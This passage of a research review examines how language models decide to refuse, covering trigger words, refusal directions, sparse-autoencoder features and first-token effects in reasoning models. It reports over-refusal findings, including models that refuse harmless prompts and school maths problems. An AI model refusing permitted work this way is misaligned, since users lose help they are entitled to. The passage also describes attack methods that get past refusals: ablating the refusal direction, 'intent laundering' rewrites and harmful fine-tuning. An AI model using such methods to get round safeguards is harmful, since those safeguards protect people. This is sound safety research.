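Comparing the effects of harm and wording requires both harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without trigger words. Researchers often estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of refusal, which are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 prompts of each of these four kinds. Harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and trigger words multiplied them by about 9 (log-odds increases of 5.12 and 2.20).

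These ratios are uncertain. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words, so the data put no upper limit on the effect of harm, and the figure of 167 depends on the fitting method. Among harmless prompts, the model refused 59% of those with trigger words and 8% of those without. But the prompts with trigger words came from XSTest and those without came from Alpaca, so other differences between the datasets may account for part of the ninefold effect.

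Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without, a gap that could be due to chance at this sample size. It refused only 12% of harmless prompts with trigger words. So harm affected refusal more than trigger words did in both models, at least when the harmful requests were as blunt as those in AdvBench.

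### How training creates triggers

Safety training pairs a whole request with a refusal but doesn't mark which part prompted the refusal. The model could learn to react to the harm, to an alarming word, or to an ordinary phrase that happens to be in the request.

*Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effect of single keywords. The researchers built five training sets from the same 256 harmful requests, one set for each of five keywords. In each set, only the answers to the roughly 51 requests with that keyword contained a refusal statement, while the other answers just explained the problem with the request. The researchers then tested the model trained on each set with 50 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts for each keyword. The drop in compliance was largely confined to prompts with the keyword that had been paired with refusals in that model's training. Because all five sets contained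 the same requests, this pairing must have caused the difference.

Harmless phrases can also become triggers for refusal. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless rewrites they tested, which keep what is left of a harmful training request without the parts that signal harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o builds each rewrite around the harmless events in the request, and if it then refuses to answer the rewrite, the researchers repeat the extraction.

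The trained model refused prompts less often as they became less similar to the training requests. The version of Llama 3 that refused 71% of the triggers refused 64% of them after a rewrite that could drop one detail, and 45% after a looser rewrite that could drop several.

Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, this time in a version of Llama 2 that they had trained only on refusals. For each question in Koala, a collection of everyday chat prompts, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the most similar hidden states at the final token, averaging similarity over the layers from the fifteenth up. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting test. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, and hidden states near the end of a prompt also reflect whether a refusal is coming, so a refused question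 might be close to the triggers only because the model refuses both.

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and add them to the training data, so that the model learns to answer the same phrasing when the harm is absent. In the uncensored Llama 3, 248 of these examples worked much better than about 22,000 everyday examples from Alpaca. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
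|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyday questions (Koala) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| Refuses hard OR-Bench prompts | 17 | 100 | 59 |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Answers harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86 | 1 | 8 |

However, the model answers more harmful requests than it does after training with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues write that the remedy brings refusals of harmless prompts below their level before training, but in their own results for this model, refusals are above that level on all five harmless benchmarks. The gain also depends on keeping the triggers close to the original requests. With the loosest rewrites, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 60%, while harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to 4%.

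The maths results are hard to explain with triggers. Word problems for schoolchildren share little wording with harmful requests, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of them. It had probably learned to refuse almost anything that didn't resemble its harmless examples.

The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them. In Jordan's tests, a similar search gave GPT-5 mini an overall refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

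### Training models to consider consequences

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models judge requests by surface cues and neglect the consequences of answering. To test this, they built another crossed benchmark, with 150 groups of four requests. Each request pairs a background sentence that suggests innocent or sinister intentions with a question that is harmful or harmless to answer. For example, one harmless request combines an admission of picking neighbours' locks with a question about the law on owning lockpicks.

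Within a group, the two harmful requests end in the same question, and so do the two harmless ones. Any difference between the model's responses to a pair must therefore come from the background sentence or from chance. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model answered harmful questions after an innocent background, among those it refused after a sinister one. They also measured how often it refused harmless questions after a sinister background, among those it answered after an innocent one.

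Most of the 12 open models did badly on at least one measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 17% of the harmful questions and refused 46% of the harmless ones. A small reasoning model based on Llama and DeepSeek-R1 answered 84% of the harmful questions and refused 9% of the harmless ones.

The background clearly affects the decision, but it is a statement about intentions rather than an alarming word. Some of these refusals are debatable, because a person might also hesitate to advise someone who has just admitted to a crime. The scoring is also noisy, since GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals and agreed with human annotators on 79 of 100 sampled answers.

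To correct the problem, Wu and colleagues built a training set of 4,000 prompts, of which 2,400 are harmful and 1,600 are harmless but sound harmful. A reasoning model wrote answers that work through the consequences before deciding whether to help, and an automatic classifier filtered them. For comparison, the researchers made a set with general reasoning about safety and another with no reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentages:

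| Training data | Answers harmful question after innocent background | Refuses harmless question after sinister background | Answers harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.6 | 26.0 | 65.6 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7 | 53.2 | 70.6 |

Training on consequences made the model much less likely to answer harmful questions, but it doubled over-refusal on the new benchmark. The other training sets led to more over-refusal, though the advantage over general safety reasoning was about 2 points, which is too small to mean much with at most 150 groups. In Mistral 7B, over-refusal on the benchmark rose from 17% to 51%, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 71% to 68%.

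Wu and colleagues also estimated which part of the prompt influenced the first six tokens of the answer. They multiplied the gradient for each prompt token by that token's vector and summed the results separately for the background and the question. The question had a clearly larger positive influence only in the model trained on consequences. In the other three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the influence was more evenly balanced or negative.

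The training was meant to produce this change. However, gradients can miss large effects, and a model that relies more on the question may still be reacting to its wording rather than to the consequences of answering it.

### Alarming words in the tests themselves

If models react to alarming words, tests full of them will make the models look safer than they are. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench overuse phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely write so openly.

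AdvBench is also repetitive. More than 45% of its 520 requests have a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request, where 1 is a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of school maths problems of the same size. HarmBench is less repetitive, with 16% of its requests having a close match at 0.85. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so a refusal rate on AdvBench is based on much less evidence than 520 distinct requests would provide. When Golchin and Wetter merged requests with a similarity above 0.9, 207 were left.

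Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the alarming cues while keeping the harmful aim. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. They conclude that the cues, rather than the harmful aim, had caused most of the refusals.

The results show that high refusal rates on these datasets are weak evidence of how models handle less obvious requests. But the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as their vocabulary, so we can't attribute the whole rise to vocabulary alone. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. Because the researchers had already merged the duplicates, their figures don't show how much repetition inflates a safety score.

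Changing a single word has a much smaller effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential word in harmful prompts, refusal fell, but an automatic classifier's harmfulness rating of the answers rose by at most 0.04. They recommend that safety evaluations control for vocabulary.

### Keyword matching or a secondary influence?

Simple keyword matching can't explain the behaviour of the 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4% of the harmful questions in StrongReject but only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain words like "kill". A model that refused every prompt containing such a word would have refused far more of the XSTest prompts. Gemini could still be relying on combinations of words, such as "kill" with "Python".

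Jordan also found that refusal depends heavily on what a request asks for. He took 265 cases, none from the collections of harmful prompts, in which a model sometimes refused to produce something usable, such as instructions or code. He replaced each request with one for an explanation of the same topic and ran the new request four times. The model never refused in 263 cases, while chance alone would predict about 29 such cases. The new requests differ in wording too, but they keep the topic, so alarming topic words alone probably didn't cause the original refusals.

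Golchin and Wetter's results are the best evidence for keyword matching, but they have another explanation. A model that judges harm poorly would also miss disguised harm, so failing to recognise a disguised request doesn't show that the model relied on keywords to recognise the plain one.

Experiments on hidden states suggest that the answer varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from Ai2, and copied parts of the hidden state from one request to the other along a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Copying along more of these directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the effect of a single harm direction. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside this set, so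 wording could also affect refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on moral content more broadly.

Alarming words can be a secondary influence overall and still decide whether a model refuses a particular prompt. Suppose a trigger word multiplies the odds of refusal by 9, as Kwon estimates. The word would raise the refusal rate of a borderline prompt from 50% to 90%, but that of a plainly harmless prompt only from 0.1% to 0.9%. This may be why alarming words had such large effects on the borderline prompts that Zhang and colleagues selected but rarely cause refusals on XSTest today.

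## Where inside the model is a prompt's harmfulness represented?

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the end of the chat template. The evidence about refusal is stronger. Part of the apparent signal of harm may come from differences in how harmful and harmless instructions end.

### One direction that controls refusal

When Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024, they did not separate harm from refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer $\ell$ and each template position $i$ after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states over each set and took the difference:

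$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_i^{\ell}(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_i^{\ell}(p)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $x_i^{\ell}(p)$ the hidden state for prompt $p$. This method, called difference-in-means, gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while otherwise changing the model little.

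Adding the direction to the models' hidden states made them refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them largely stop refusing harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

However, the direction could represent harmfulness just as easily as refusal. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The reply about yoga fits either interpretation, since the model may have started to represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have started to refuse and then generated a plausible reason.

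### One direction or many?

A direction that is enough to control refusal need not be the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for any direction that raises refusal when added and lowers it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless prompts alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture

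$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N \geq 0$$

where the $b$ vectors are at right angles to each other and at least one $\lambda$ is above zero. In a two-dimensional cone, $b_1$, $b_2$ and any blend of the two all control refusal.

Two directions at right angles can still interact, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that don't affect each other this way at any layer. They found several, so more than one mechanism can probably produce a refusal.

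The gradient search also found cleaner directions than averaging did, apparently because the averaged direction includes some information unrelated to refusal. Removing the averaged direction lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The drop was about 40% smaller when a direction found by the gradient search was removed instead.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question lacks a necessary detail or the model can't do the task. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety-related types were closer to each other than to the rest.

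Yet all 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing context. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. The types of refusal seem to share a common component, with further components specific to the reason for refusing.

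The shared core doesn't depend on English vocabulary. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction computed in one language also works in others.

The location depends on the individual model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had the same pretraining data and safety training but different random seeds. The cosine between their refusal directions was close to zero. But after the researchers rotated one model's hidden states to align with another's, a refusal direction taken from another model controlled refusal in 11 of 12 models. So the models had learned similar mechanisms but stored them in different coordinates.

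### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by using the model's mistakes. They sorted plainly worded instructions into four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | correct | mistake |
| Harmless | mistake | correct |

Harm and refusal always go together when a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so if the hidden states of these prompts form two clusters, the clusters could reflect either one. Prompts that the model handles incorrectly help distinguish the two possibilities. A harmful instruction that the model answers should cluster with the refused harmful ones if hidden states group by harm, and with the answered harmless ones if they group by refusal.

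The researchers calculated the centres of the two correct clusters and measured which centre the mistakes were closer to. The answer depended on the position:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | harmful, refused | harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | harmless, answered | harmful, refused |

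The mistakes grouped by the prompt's harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the three tokens just before the template. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the correct side in every model.

Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, so the difference must come from what the model computes at each one. The models seem to form refusals at the template tokens, because they refused far fewer harmful instructions when those tokens were missing. Leong and colleagues' edits to hidden states at the template also suggest this.

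Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the template. The hidden states there might still represent harm, and the model might have misclassified these prompts, for example by refusing a harmless prompt because it classified it as harmful. Clusters alone can't rule this out, although the model would have to classify the prompt correctly at the end of the instruction and incorrectly a few tokens later.

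### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions have different effects.

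The researchers therefore asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. (Their online post reverses the two answers at one point.) A harmful request normally makes a refusal more likely, but here it calls for "Certainly", which usually begins a helpful answer.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

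| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer in both cases. Adding it leads to "Sorry" in an ordinary chat and to "Certainly" in this test, so it can't simply favour certain words. It probably affects something the model uses to judge harm.

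The refusal direction led to "No" in both rows, even though "No" is the wrong answer about the bomb. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction directly triggers words that express refusal and generally leaves the model's judgement unchanged. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish, because a direction that favours "No" would keep the answer about the cake at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would have avoided this problem.

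A reader of the post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce whichever refusal-like words suit the context. They added that when the question doesn't specify the two possible answers, a steered model sometimes produces a refusal instead of an answer.

### Harm or punctuation?

The last token of an instruction can be a word, a full stop or a question mark, and its hidden state encodes which one it is. If harmful instructions tend to end differently from harmless ones, the difference between their average hidden states will include the difference in endings.

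Chang and colleagues found this problem when they computed harmfulness directions at the same position in 75 models, each with about a billion parameters. The identity of the last token accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in where prompts fell along the direction in 71 of the models, and 3% to 5% in the other four. The harmful instructions, which came from AdvBench and similar collections, ended in a word 84% of the time, compared with only 19% for the harmless ones, which came from Alpaca.

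This could weaken the clustering result of Zhao and colleagues. If their harmful instructions also shared a typical ending, that alone would make the ones the model answered resemble the ones it refused. Reply inversion is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that represented only a missing full stop would turn "No" into "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues also used larger models, which may represent harm more clearly.

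The directions in the small models reflected more than how the prompts ended. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, separately trained models still largely agreed, in most of the data recipes, on which prompts lay further along the harmfulness direction, with a correlation of 0.74. The researchers did not establish that this agreement reflected harm. Giving every instruction the same final punctuation before computing the direction would be a simple improvement.

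The refusal direction did better on the same test. When two models differed only in random seed, the one that placed a prompt further along its refusal direction tended to refuse that prompt more often. The correlation was 0.58 at the last template token in a late layer, and it was just as high among prompts with the same final instruction token. At template positions before the last two, the correlation never exceeded 0.23. For the harmfulness direction, the correlation was at most 0.14.

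Chang and colleagues then tested whether a prompt's position along the refusal direction affects whether a model refuses it. They used about 3,200 disguised harmful requests. Two copies of one pretrained model refused almost the same prompts, with a correlation of about 0.98, while models with different seeds had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84. The researchers took two models with different seeds and, for each prompt, shifted one model's hidden states along its own refusal direction to match the prompt's relative position in the other model. The correlation between the two models rose to about 0.90, roughly halfway to the correlation between the two copies.

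The edit changes one number per prompt, so much of the difference between the two models' refusals depends on this direction. But the researchers made the change at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer, so the result doesn't show that editing a single position is enough.

### Does the model believe that the request is harmful?

Zhao and colleagues describe the clusters in terms of belief. They say that a model may refuse a harmless prompt even though it internally believes it is harmless, and that some attacks suppress refusal without changing the model's belief that the request is harmful.

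The model's "belief" about a prompt is measured by which of two averages the hidden state is closer to. Every prompt therefore gets a "belief", including prompts for which the question of harm makes no sense. A word-counting program could also separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, and we wouldn't say that it believed anything.

Another of their results has the same weakness. After they trained models to accept harmful instructions, the hidden states still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The models may still have represented the requests as harmful, or the separation may reflect only differences in topic. A request about fraud is still about fraud after the training, and a model needs to represent the topic to answer.

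Reply inversion comes closer to evidence of belief, because the edit changes the model's answers about harm as well as whether it refuses. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo-3, the same edits affected moral judgements and refusal differently, which also supports a distinction between the two. Models seem to have usable information about harm that doesn't always affect their refusals. Calling this information a belief suggests that it would also guide the model's answers to many other questions, which a single yes-or-no question can't establish.

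This information can help detect harmful prompts whether or not it amounts to a belief. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by which cluster its hidden state at the last instruction token is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 17.8%. Across several kinds of attack, Latent Guard performed comparably to Llama Guard 3 or better.

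The persuasion prompts were all harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them. Latent Guard doesn't flag everything, since it was also good at recognising harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. But the comparison included no other harmless prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often Latent Guard would raise false alarms in ordinary use. Latent Guard also missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model already computes the hidden states it uses.

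### Which parts of a request lead to refusal?

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study what in earlier layers contributes to the refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of learned components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

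*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a small study of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers measured how far a prompt's hidden state at layer 15 and the last template token lay along the refusal direction. They then computed the gradient of this measurement with respect to the hidden states at layer 5, which shows the early change that would increase it most. They looked for the features that best matched that change. To test a feature, they added it only at the prompt's tokens and let the model answer without further edits.

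They used three harmless prompts that the model normally answers:

| Prompt about | Feature added | Resulting refusal |
|---|---|---|
| a strategy for hugging someone | sexual content | declines to write sexually explicit material |
| a lab experiment on a new bacterium | infectious disease | warns of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| getting a client to pay for a service | scam | declines to explain how to scam people |

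In each case the refusal matched the feature. When the refusal direction itself was added to the hugging prompt, the model produced a more general objection about consent and cultural differences. For the same prompt, the features that pushed hardest against refusal included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings. The early layers seem to represent several interpretations of a prompt, some of which favour refusal more than others.

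This fits Zhang and colleagues' results on single words, in which late layers apparently turned many facts about words into one common shift. Those facts could include features such as "scam" and "infectious disease".

The researchers wrote the three prompts to be borderline and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The model answered all three without the edit, so the experiment shows that adding a feature can cause a refusal, but not which features cause refusals in practice.

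*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing features related to harm in Gemma and Llama models also weakened later features related to refusal. Some of the features respond to very little text. For example, features labelled "risky behavior" became active on the word "overdosing".

More than a few such features are responsible for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found many backup features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of the features they identified as critical to refusal, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts tested. The researchers infer that these features switch on only when others are missing. A feature may therefore be important even if suppressing it changes nothing, because another may have taken its place.

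Most of the critical features had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the labels may be poor or that the features may encode general grammar. Some of the features may actually respond to punctuation, since sentence endings strongly affected Chang and colleagues' harmfulness directions.

### From the middle layers to the answer

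Whether harm and refusal look separate also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. The directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers might conclude that harm and refusal were a single signal.

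Chua and colleagues found a similar structure in five model families. They used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, so differences in how the prompts end could affect their results too.

The researchers also measured the harm and refusal signals in the answer by averaging hidden states over its first 32 tokens. Successful attacks had weakened one or both signals while the model read the prompt. Once the model began to write a harmful answer, the harm signal rose again, even after attacks that had suppressed it in the prompt. This may be because the answer contains openly harmful text, whereas the prompt had disguised it. The size of the increase is uncertain because they measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values.

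The later signal usually came too late to stop the answer. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models so that harmful requests and harmful answers would activate both directions together. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the average attack success rate fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its original level, and over-refusal also fell. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

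## Can the first token or one sentence of reasoning decide whether the answer is safe?

In ordinary chat models, the opening words of an answer strongly influence whether the rest is harmful. Reasoning models first write a trace, often hundreds of words long, so the decision could come at the start of the trace, partway through or at the end. There is evidence for each, even in the same model.

### Why the first words matter in ordinary chat models

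Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it changes a model's choice of words mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. The training data may explain this. According to *One Trigger Token Is Enough* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people usually decline a request at the start of a reply rather than in the middle, and the training examples follow the same pattern. A model therefore gets little practice at abandoning a harmful answer it has already begun.

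Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. To reduce this effect, Qi and colleagues propose penalising changes to the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its response during fine-tuning. The model can then learn the new task while still starting refusals as it did before.

Another remedy is to make the original training affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training, so even standard training has some effect beyond the opening.

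Gu and colleagues instead take advantage of the shallow training. They collect a model's refusals, count how often each token comes first, and make the model start every answer with a token drawn in those proportions. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the token is nearly always "I". When they did this with Vicuna 7B, another chat model, the attack success rate on one set of plainly harmful requests fell from 15% to 0%. The rate was at most 6% under seven of eight kinds of attack, but 46% under the other.

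The forced token had little effect on ordinary answers. GPT-4's average rating of Vicuna's answers to everyday instructions fell from 4.03 to 3.91 out of 5. The same token led to refusals on harmful prompts and useful answers on harmless ones, so it did not decide the outcome by itself. It probably made refusal more likely when something in the prompt already favored refusal.

### A few words rather than a few positions

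Safety training can also be concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* looks for these words by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the base model it came from. The instruct model first answers a harmful prompt $x$. At each position $t$ of that answer, the researchers then compare the probabilities that the two models give to every token $v$ as the next one:

$$\Delta_t(v) = p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

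Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the instruct model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.1, the difference is 0.5. The researchers average the differences over all positions and prompts and call the 50 tokens with the highest averages safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma. Many of these can occur anywhere in an answer.

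To test whether the tokens matter, the researchers made them more likely at every step, or blocked them completely, while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. They did the same with random tokens. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Change | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Made more likely | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Blocked | 41.5 | 34.0 |

Making the safety tokens more likely almost eliminated harmful answers. But blocking all 50 of them raised the attack success rate by only 8 points, so the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them. The researchers conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, but the second result doesn't support that. The test also used only harmful prompts, and a model pushed towards "cannot" at every step would probably refuse many harmless prompts.

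When the researchers fine-tuned the instruct model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, its safety fell, and so did its probabilities for the safety tokens. To counter this, they penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities on these tokens, with larger penalties for tokens that had a higher average difference. The model can still change its use of other tokens largely freely. Unlike the method of Qi and colleagues, the penalty applies throughout the answer.

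A harmful training example can interfere with this, because the original model also becomes less likely to refuse when given the start of a harmful answer. The method therefore also uses the original model's probabilities when given the answer without the prompt. In tests on four models, with up to 10% harmful data, attack success rates were 6% to 9% on StrongReject and 14% to 30% on HarmBench. Accuracy on the new tasks was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

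### A drop at the first token of reasoning

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers three reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-14B here. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its much larger model R1. The researchers paired each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The match is loosest for R1-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from a version of Qwen specialised in maths.

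The researchers wanted to know whether the reasoning models had lost the refusal signal found in the chat models. They first looked for the signal's source among the attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from other positions. They rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, such as changing "make a bomb" to "build a model", and used an attribution method to pick the 200 heads that contributed most to refusal in each chat model.

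They then switched those heads off while the chat model processed harmful prompts, and recorded how the hidden states changed at each layer. They subtracted the change inherited from the layer below, averaged the result and reversed its sign. This gave a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$. The refusal projection strength at position $t$ is the average, over all $L$ layers, of how far the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ extends along that vector:

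$$S_t = \frac{v_1 \cdot h_{1,t} + v_2 \cdot h_{2,t} + \dots + v_L \cdot h_{L,t}}{L}$$

Adding the vectors to the reasoning models lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 45% to 21% in R1-Llama-8B and from 59% to 27% in R1-Qwen-7B.

While the models read harmful prompts, the reasoning models' projections partly followed those of their chat partners. At the first generated token, the chat models' projections stayed high and the reasoning models' fell. To measure the change, Yang and colleagues took the gap between the two models, $G_t = S_t^{\text{chat}} - S_t^{\text{reasoning}}$, and calculated how much it widened between the last token of the prompt ($t = -1$) and the first generated token ($t = 0$). They divided this by the average size of the four projections:

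$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\frac{1}{4}\left(|S_{-1}^{\text{chat}}| + |S_{-1}^{\text{reasoning}}| + |S_0^{\text{chat}}| + |S_0^{\text{reasoning}}|\right)}$$

Suppose both models' projections are 4 at the end of the prompt, and the chat model's stays at 4 while the reasoning model's falls to 1. The gap widens from 0 to 3 and the average projection is 3.25, so $R$ is 3/3.25, or 92%. $R$ is therefore not the percentage of the signal that the reasoning model loses, and it can be as high as 400%. It would also rise if the chat model's projection went up and the reasoning model's stayed the same.

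On 100 harmful prompts per pair, $R$ averaged 189% for R1-Llama-8B, 20% for R1-Qwen-7B and 100% for R1-Qwen-14B. R1-Qwen-7B had the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than R1-Llama-8B on both StrongReject and JailbreakBench, so it is hard to treat the drop as the general explanation for unsafe answers.

R1-Llama-8B's projection also fell noticeably on harmless prompts, so its drop isn't specific to harmful ones. R1-Qwen-7B's projection stayed fairly stable on harmless prompts. Part of the drop may reflect which word comes first, because a token's hidden state encodes the token itself. The chat models tend to start refusals with "I", whereas the reasoning models start almost everything with "Okay" or "Alright".

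### Changing the first token

A better test of whether the start of the trace matters is to change it. Yang and colleagues made two of the models begin their reasoning with safety-related phrases of one to eight tokens, from the single word "Safety" to "Let's think about safety first." In a separate test, they added the refusal vectors to the hidden states at the first generated token only. The attack success rates on StrongReject, in percent, were:

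| Start of the reasoning | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| 1 token | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 tokens | 22.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 tokens | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 tokens | 27.8 | 8.3 |
| 5 tokens | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| 6 tokens | 25.9 | 9.9 |
| 7 tokens | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| 8 tokens | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0 | 7.3 |

A one-word opening prevented most of the harmful answers, and longer openings were not reliably better. The researchers tried only one phrase of each length, so the differences between rows may come from the wording rather than the length. They also didn't test a neutral opening, such as "Music", to show how much of the effect came from simply replacing "Okay". The refusal vector result makes this omission less of a concern because that edit adds no words.

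The researchers then trained a token of their own. Every token enters the model as a vector, and they started with the vector for "Safety" and adjusted its 3,584 or 4,096 numbers on 1,000 examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They placed this learned token right where the reasoning begins. For comparison, they trained another token in the same way but placed it at the front of the prompt. These are the attack success rates in percent:

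| Model and test | No learned token | Front of prompt | Start of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
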